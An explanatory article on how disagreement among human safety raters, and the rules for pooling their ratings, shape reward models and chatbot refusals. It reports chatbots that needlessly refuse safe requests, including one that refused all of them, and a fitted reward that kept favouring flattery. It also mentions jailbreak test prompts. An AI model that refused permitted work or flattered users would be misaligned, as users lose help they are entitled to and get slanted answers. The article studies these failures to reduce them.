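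Ratings also differed between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, and older people to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. People with a college education called that unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe.

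### Mistakes, unclear instructions and values

Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreements into three kinds. Some come from mistakes in carrying out the task, such as judging the user instead of the chatbot, and call for better training. Others come from unclear instructions, which need to be made clearer. The paper treats the objections to changing the subject and to follow-up questions as signs of this problem. The rest come from differences in values, such as those between demographic groups, and call for a discussion of whose views should count.

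The policy models find the rules, but the researchers decide which kind of disagreement each rule represents, and they could have classified many rules differently. A rater who objects to a friendly reply to a hateful message may have misread the task, or may think that friendliness towards hatred is harmful. Millennials and older people may have the same values but read the instructions differently. College-educated raters may just have been more likely to see the tea as medical advice. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why, and that unclear instructions and differences in values are often hard to tell apart.

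Carelessness complicates this further, since a rater who passes everything could be very lenient or not paying attention. The rater's speed is useful evidence for telling the two apart. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from their own analysis, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues kept all 123. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

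Experiments can separate the three kinds better than a single round of labels. If people rate the same answer twice, careless mistakes should often change. If they rate it again under clearer instructions, disagreements caused by the wording should shrink. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did something similar in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with language models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. They repeated the same instructions, reworded them without changing the meaning, and then changed how strict they were, for example from "must not" to "should avoid".

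Switching from strict to lenient instructions changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating them did. The models therefore followed the intended threshold, but differences in wording that should not have mattered also affected their verdicts. Depending on the model, 18–43% of all changes occurred in clear cases where only the wording was different. These figures would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose ambiguous items for half of their main sample.

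Clearer instructions can hide a difference in values between human raters. A rater who thinks that changing the subject is harmful can still follow an instruction to call it safe. Similarly, the labellers of driving scenes agreed more once they had all learned the same strict standard. Whoever writes the clearer instructions also has to choose a threshold. One dataset that Weng and colleagues used avoids this choice because each of its 1,476 recordings has both a strict and a lenient human label. The two labels differ for about 10% of the recordings.

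## What a language model learns from pooled ratings

Training data usually needs one label per answer, so when strict and lenient raters disagree, developers need a rule for combining their verdicts. That rule affects the severity at which answers are labelled unsafe, even if the raters' judgements stay the same. Suppose five raters start calling answers unsafe at severities of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. If one objection is enough, the threshold is 2. A majority vote raises it to 5, where the third rater objects, and requiring all five to object raises it to 8.

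Each answer often goes to only a few raters. If three of the five vote on each answer, the majority's threshold is 3 for three of the ten possible panels, 5 for four and 6 for the other three. Two answers with a severity of 5.5 can then get different labels just because different people rated them.

### How the pooling rule changes the trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how different ways of combining ratings affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities, on a five-point scale. Each of the 1,761 answers had about three raters, who gave different ratings roughly 85% of the time. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven small language models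 on each version. Another model scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 1.

| Pooling rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Take the average | −0.229 |
| Take the majority | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Use only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The amount of data probably explains part of this. Only about 260 answers had unanimous ratings, while keeping every rating gives 5,475 examples. But averaging worked much better than using the first rater, even though both produce one label per answer. That may be because an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. Lower toxicity also isn't always an improvement, because the test did not count refusals, and a model that refused everything would score very low on toxicity.

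Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. In the survey, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's (p = 0.002). Differences between raters therefore carry over into the trained model, though the difference between these models was less than half as large as that between keeping every rating and taking the majority.

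### Majority votes on borderline posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where majority voting hides disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The raters disagreed about nearly half of the posts. In the test set, they split only between hateful and offensive on 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%), so all three objected to the post but disagreed about how bad it was.

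We would expect this pattern if raters use different thresholds. The paper's significance test shows that raters disagreed more often about offensive posts (67.9%) than about hateful (50.5%) or normal ones (35.5%), but it doesn't directly test the 42.6% figure. Some of the difference between categories must arise because "offensive" is the middle category, so raters can err towards either "normal" or "hateful".

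The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, to predict the labels:

| Training data | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Share of votes for each label | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| Separate output for each of 106 raters, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% |

Scores are lower on disputed posts partly because the "correct" label there is usually just what two of three people chose. The majority-trained model's confidence in its wrong answers is more worrying. When it was wrong about a post on the boundary between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%, compared with 49.5% for the model with separate outputs. A majority vote gives a 2-to-1 split the same label as a unanimous decision, so the model never learns which cases people dispute.

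Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate different thresholds from noise with only three raters per post. A 2-to-1 split may mean only that one rater misread the post. They have some evidence against carelessness, because raters highlighted the words that led to their decisions. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels on boundary posts, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. The raters in these pairs noticed much the same thing and judged it differently, though they may also have understood the labels differently.

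### One score for everyone

Chatbot developers often collect comparisons instead of labels. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually another language model, learns to give every response a score, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The standard formula for fitting the scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

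**chance that raters prefer A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))**

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer a refusal to an answer, and 40% strongly prefer the answer. The reward model learns only that the refusal wins 60% of comparisons, so it scores the refusal higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the refusal is worth 1 point more to each person in the first group, and the answer is worth 10 points more to each person in the second, the answer is better by 3.4 points on average. The reward model would still favour the refusal by 0.41, and this gap would be the same if the first group had the strong preference and the second had the slight one.

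How often the chatbot then refuses also depends on how far training can move it from the model it started as. Developers usually penalise such movement. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for the chatbot is:

**odds of refusing = odds in the starting model × e^(score gap ÷ β)**

If β is 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of refusal by about 58. Training would then raise a 10% refusal rate on this request to 87%, and a 1% rate to 37%. Without the penalty, the chatbot would always refuse. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also emphasises that the outcome depends on the starting model as well as on the raters.

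### Borda count and hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, their term for differences that affect raters' choices but aren't recorded in the reward model's input, such as who made each comparison. They proved that with hidden context, a reward model that gives each response a single score ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other responses.

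Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted wins match its actual wins. A common penalty on large scores makes this match slightly inexact but doesn't change the ranking. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with the most actual wins gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally common, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

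A request might have three possible responses: a refusal, a guarded answer that leaves out the riskiest details, and a full answer. Of the raters, 60% might like the refusal best and the full answer least, while the other 40% like the guarded answer best and the refusal least.

| | Wins against refusal | Wins against guarded answer | Wins against full answer | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
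| Guarded answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full answer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The guarded answer wins, although most raters would rather have a refusal. If the data contained no full answers, the refusal would win. The outcome therefore depends on whoever decided to include full answers, which nobody ranked first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that reward training can go against the majority in this way, and argues that every method of learning from preferences amounts to a collective decision rule.

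Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences under this rule. If the 60% pretended to like the guarded answer least, its Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, and they would get the refusal they prefer.

Each rater just gives a ranking, so someone who finds a response appalling can only rank it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although the students who need them lose far more than the others gain. But the researchers warn that giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

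They also proved that the fitted ranking matches the average benefit if differences between raters are random and equally large for every response. Differences in caution don't meet this condition, because strict and lenient raters agree about harmless responses and disagree about risky ones. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes another way of fitting scores that aims to recover it, so it needs further assumptions about how people choose.

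### Scores that record disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. If raters disagree about a response, its distribution is wide. Developers can then rank responses by a low percentile instead of the average. Suppose a harmful but helpful response has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safe response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful response has the higher average, but the safe one ranks higher by first percentile, at 0.5 compared with −0.3.

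To test this, the researchers used a public dataset in which some raters had been told to pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They didn't include each rater's instruction in the reward model's input. They measured how often the model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and how often its scores matched raters' choices of the more helpful response.

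| Reward model | Prefers harmful response | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When ranked by average, the distributional model did worse than the single score, so the improvement came from using a low percentile. The percentile is another choice of threshold. The first percentile gives the most dissatisfied raters nearly all the influence, but this doesn't necessarily make the chatbot more cautious, because a refusal also gets a low score if some raters strongly dislike it.

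The raters in this test differed because they had different instructions. Disagreement might be harder to detect among raters who follow the same instructions but differ in strictness. The researchers tested only the reward model and did not train a chatbot with it.

### Do cautious raters produce chatbots that refuse too much?

That seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) warns that vague instructions force raters to rely on personal biases, which can make a model overly cautious. In one of the paper's experiments, some raters favoured responses that gave people at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

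Mu and colleagues' first chatbot trained on human safety ratings refused every safe request in the test. They traced this to the mix of responses in the data. Raters generated four responses to each prompt and scored them, but for safe requests, only a third of the data included a refusal with a low score. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons. As with the full answer in the Borda example, the result depended on which responses were compared as well as on the raters' opinions of them.

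To correct this, the researchers added refusals to the data as examples of bad responses to safe requests, but the retrained chatbot still refused about 15% of safe requests. Its raters had months of experience and detailed guidelines, so beginners' caution doesn't explain the refusals. But Mu and colleagues did not measure how strict each rater was. To test whether raters' strictness causes refusals, someone could train one chatbot on strict raters' choices and another on lenient raters' choices between the same responses, then count each chatbot's refusals. Ali and colleagues made a similar comparison between women's and men's ratings, but they measured toxicity instead of refusals.

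### Writing the threshold down

Mu and colleagues' own remedy is to replace most of the safety ratings with written rules:

1. Researchers break the safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user".
2. They rank combinations of these statements. For a request the chatbot should decline, a brief, polite refusal comes first, a judgemental refusal lower, and compliance last.
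3. A language model, the grader, estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a response.
4. A program multiplies these probabilities by fitted weights and adds them to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

If the chatbot refuses a safe request during training, the rules penalise it immediately, whether or not anyone has collected an example of a bad refusal. Researchers who didn't know which chatbot had produced each response then judged the results:

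| Training | Safe requests not refused | Responses without disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| With human safety ratings | 84.7% | 100% |
| With written rules | 97.0% | 97.3% |

Mu and colleagues needed only 518 human-labelled responses for the rules, but they also had to tune the grader's instructions by hand and use a large model as the grader. The largest model judged 94% of statements correctly and the smallest 44%. The researchers expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as judging an essay.

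Someone still has to choose the threshold, as with instructions for raters, and Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have done so before training starts. Even with the rules fixed, changing the proportion of training requests that the chatbot should refuse made it either safer but more prone to needless refusals, or less safe but less prone to them.

People who know the rules still disagree about how to apply them. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two experts trained in a company's advertising policy judged 200 artificial images. They disagreed about 17% of the ordinary ones and 24% of those chosen because models had disagreed about them. In another test, when a model was given a written policy for judging images, the share of unsafe images it missed fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. The test set exaggerates the model's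 initial weakness because it contained only images that a similar model had misjudged without the policy. Only 46 of the 918 images were safe, too few to show much about how often the model wrongly flags safe images.

A bias can also persist despite a rule against it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) took the choices of a language model that followed a written constitution and fitted a reward to them, with a visible weight for each kind of behaviour. The constitution discouraged flattery, but the fitted reward still gave flattery a positive weight. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could correct it by requiring undesirable behaviours to have a weight of zero or less. Someone had to decide which behaviours were undesirable, and a bias that none of the weighted behaviours describes would be harder to find.

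### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a system's operator choose whose ratings count. The program learns to predict how each of more than 17,000 people would rate a new online comment for toxicity. The operator describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The program fills the seats at random with matching raters and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the averages.

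Juries designed by 16 online moderators changed a mean of 13.6% of decisions compared with a standard model. Pairs of raters disagreed about the affected comments 46.4% of the time, versus 37.2% for the rest. We would expect this if choosing a jury changes decisions partly by moving the threshold. In the five-rater example, choosing the raters with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5 sets the majority's threshold at 3, while choosing those at 5, 6 and 8 sets it at 6.

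Demographic groups are a crude way to choose a threshold. On a scale from 0 to 4, a model without information about the raters missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Information about raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and information about each individual reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual rather than the group. Someone who wants a jury of a certain strictness could instead select jurors by how strict each is estimated to be.

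Asking a language model to play the jurors is cheaper but doesn't seem to work well. When Rastogi and colleagues told a model to rate images as, say, an Asian woman from Generation X would, its ratings moved only slightly closer to those of the people described, and not consistently.

Jury learning needs a record of who gave each rating, and often private details about the raters, such as sexual orientation, which could leak. It also gives a lot of power to whoever picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition, and acknowledge that the person picking it could leave out a group because they dislike its views.

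### A reward model for each rater

A developer can also learn a separate reward for each rater. Few people supply enough comparisons to train a whole model, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses LoRe, a method in which everyone shares a small set of basic scores and each person has their own weights. Suppose the two basic scores are usefulness and caution. A full answer gets 1 for usefulness and 0 for caution, and a refusal gets 0 and 1. Anna gives usefulness a weight of 0.3 and caution 0.7, so she prefers the refusal, while Ben has the reverse weights and prefers the answer. The program only has to estimate two numbers per person, though it still needs enough varied comparisons to learn the basic scores.

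Learning a separate reward for each rater preserves information that pooling would lose, including which raters object to what. But to train one chatbot, the developer needs a voting rule that combines the personal rankings to pick a single winner. Muhumuza and colleagues used about the simplest such rule, averaging the outputs for 106 raters, and it didn't improve accuracy on disputed posts. *The Sign Estimator* also notes that personalised methods either require more computation or change the standard training process.

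### Sending disputed cases to another rater

Developers can also choose which rater to ask about each case. Liu and colleagues have three fast language models rate every image. If they disagree, each sees the others' arguments and votes again. If they still disagree, three stronger models decide by majority vote. This reserves the stronger models for difficult cases, but every image needs several ratings to identify which cases are difficult.

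Sending disagreements to a senior rater works best when some of the first raters have made a mistake that a better rater can spot. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, a more skilled rater only adds another threshold. In the five-rater example, the raters disagree about every case with a severity from 2 up to 8. If all of these cases go to one senior rater with a threshold of 4, the threshold for the whole dataset becomes 4, whatever the other five think.

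### When the chatbot has to answer

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks require a single decision, so any of these methods must eventually resolve the disagreement. Alternatively, the chatbot could vary its behaviour. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a policy can't reflect a lack of consensus if it always gives the same response, and proposes aligning the policy with the population's preferences in proportion to how many people hold them. If a chatbot applied this literally to the request that 60% of raters would refuse, it would refuse 60% of the time. That may be fair on a matter of taste. But if the request is dangerous and the chatbot decides independently each time, a user who tries five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.6^5).

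Developers could instead give every user a chatbot with that user's own threshold. This would suit Anna and Ben when a response affects only the person who asked for it. But if Ben asks for working malware, the people at risk include Anna, who would have wanted the chatbot to refuse.
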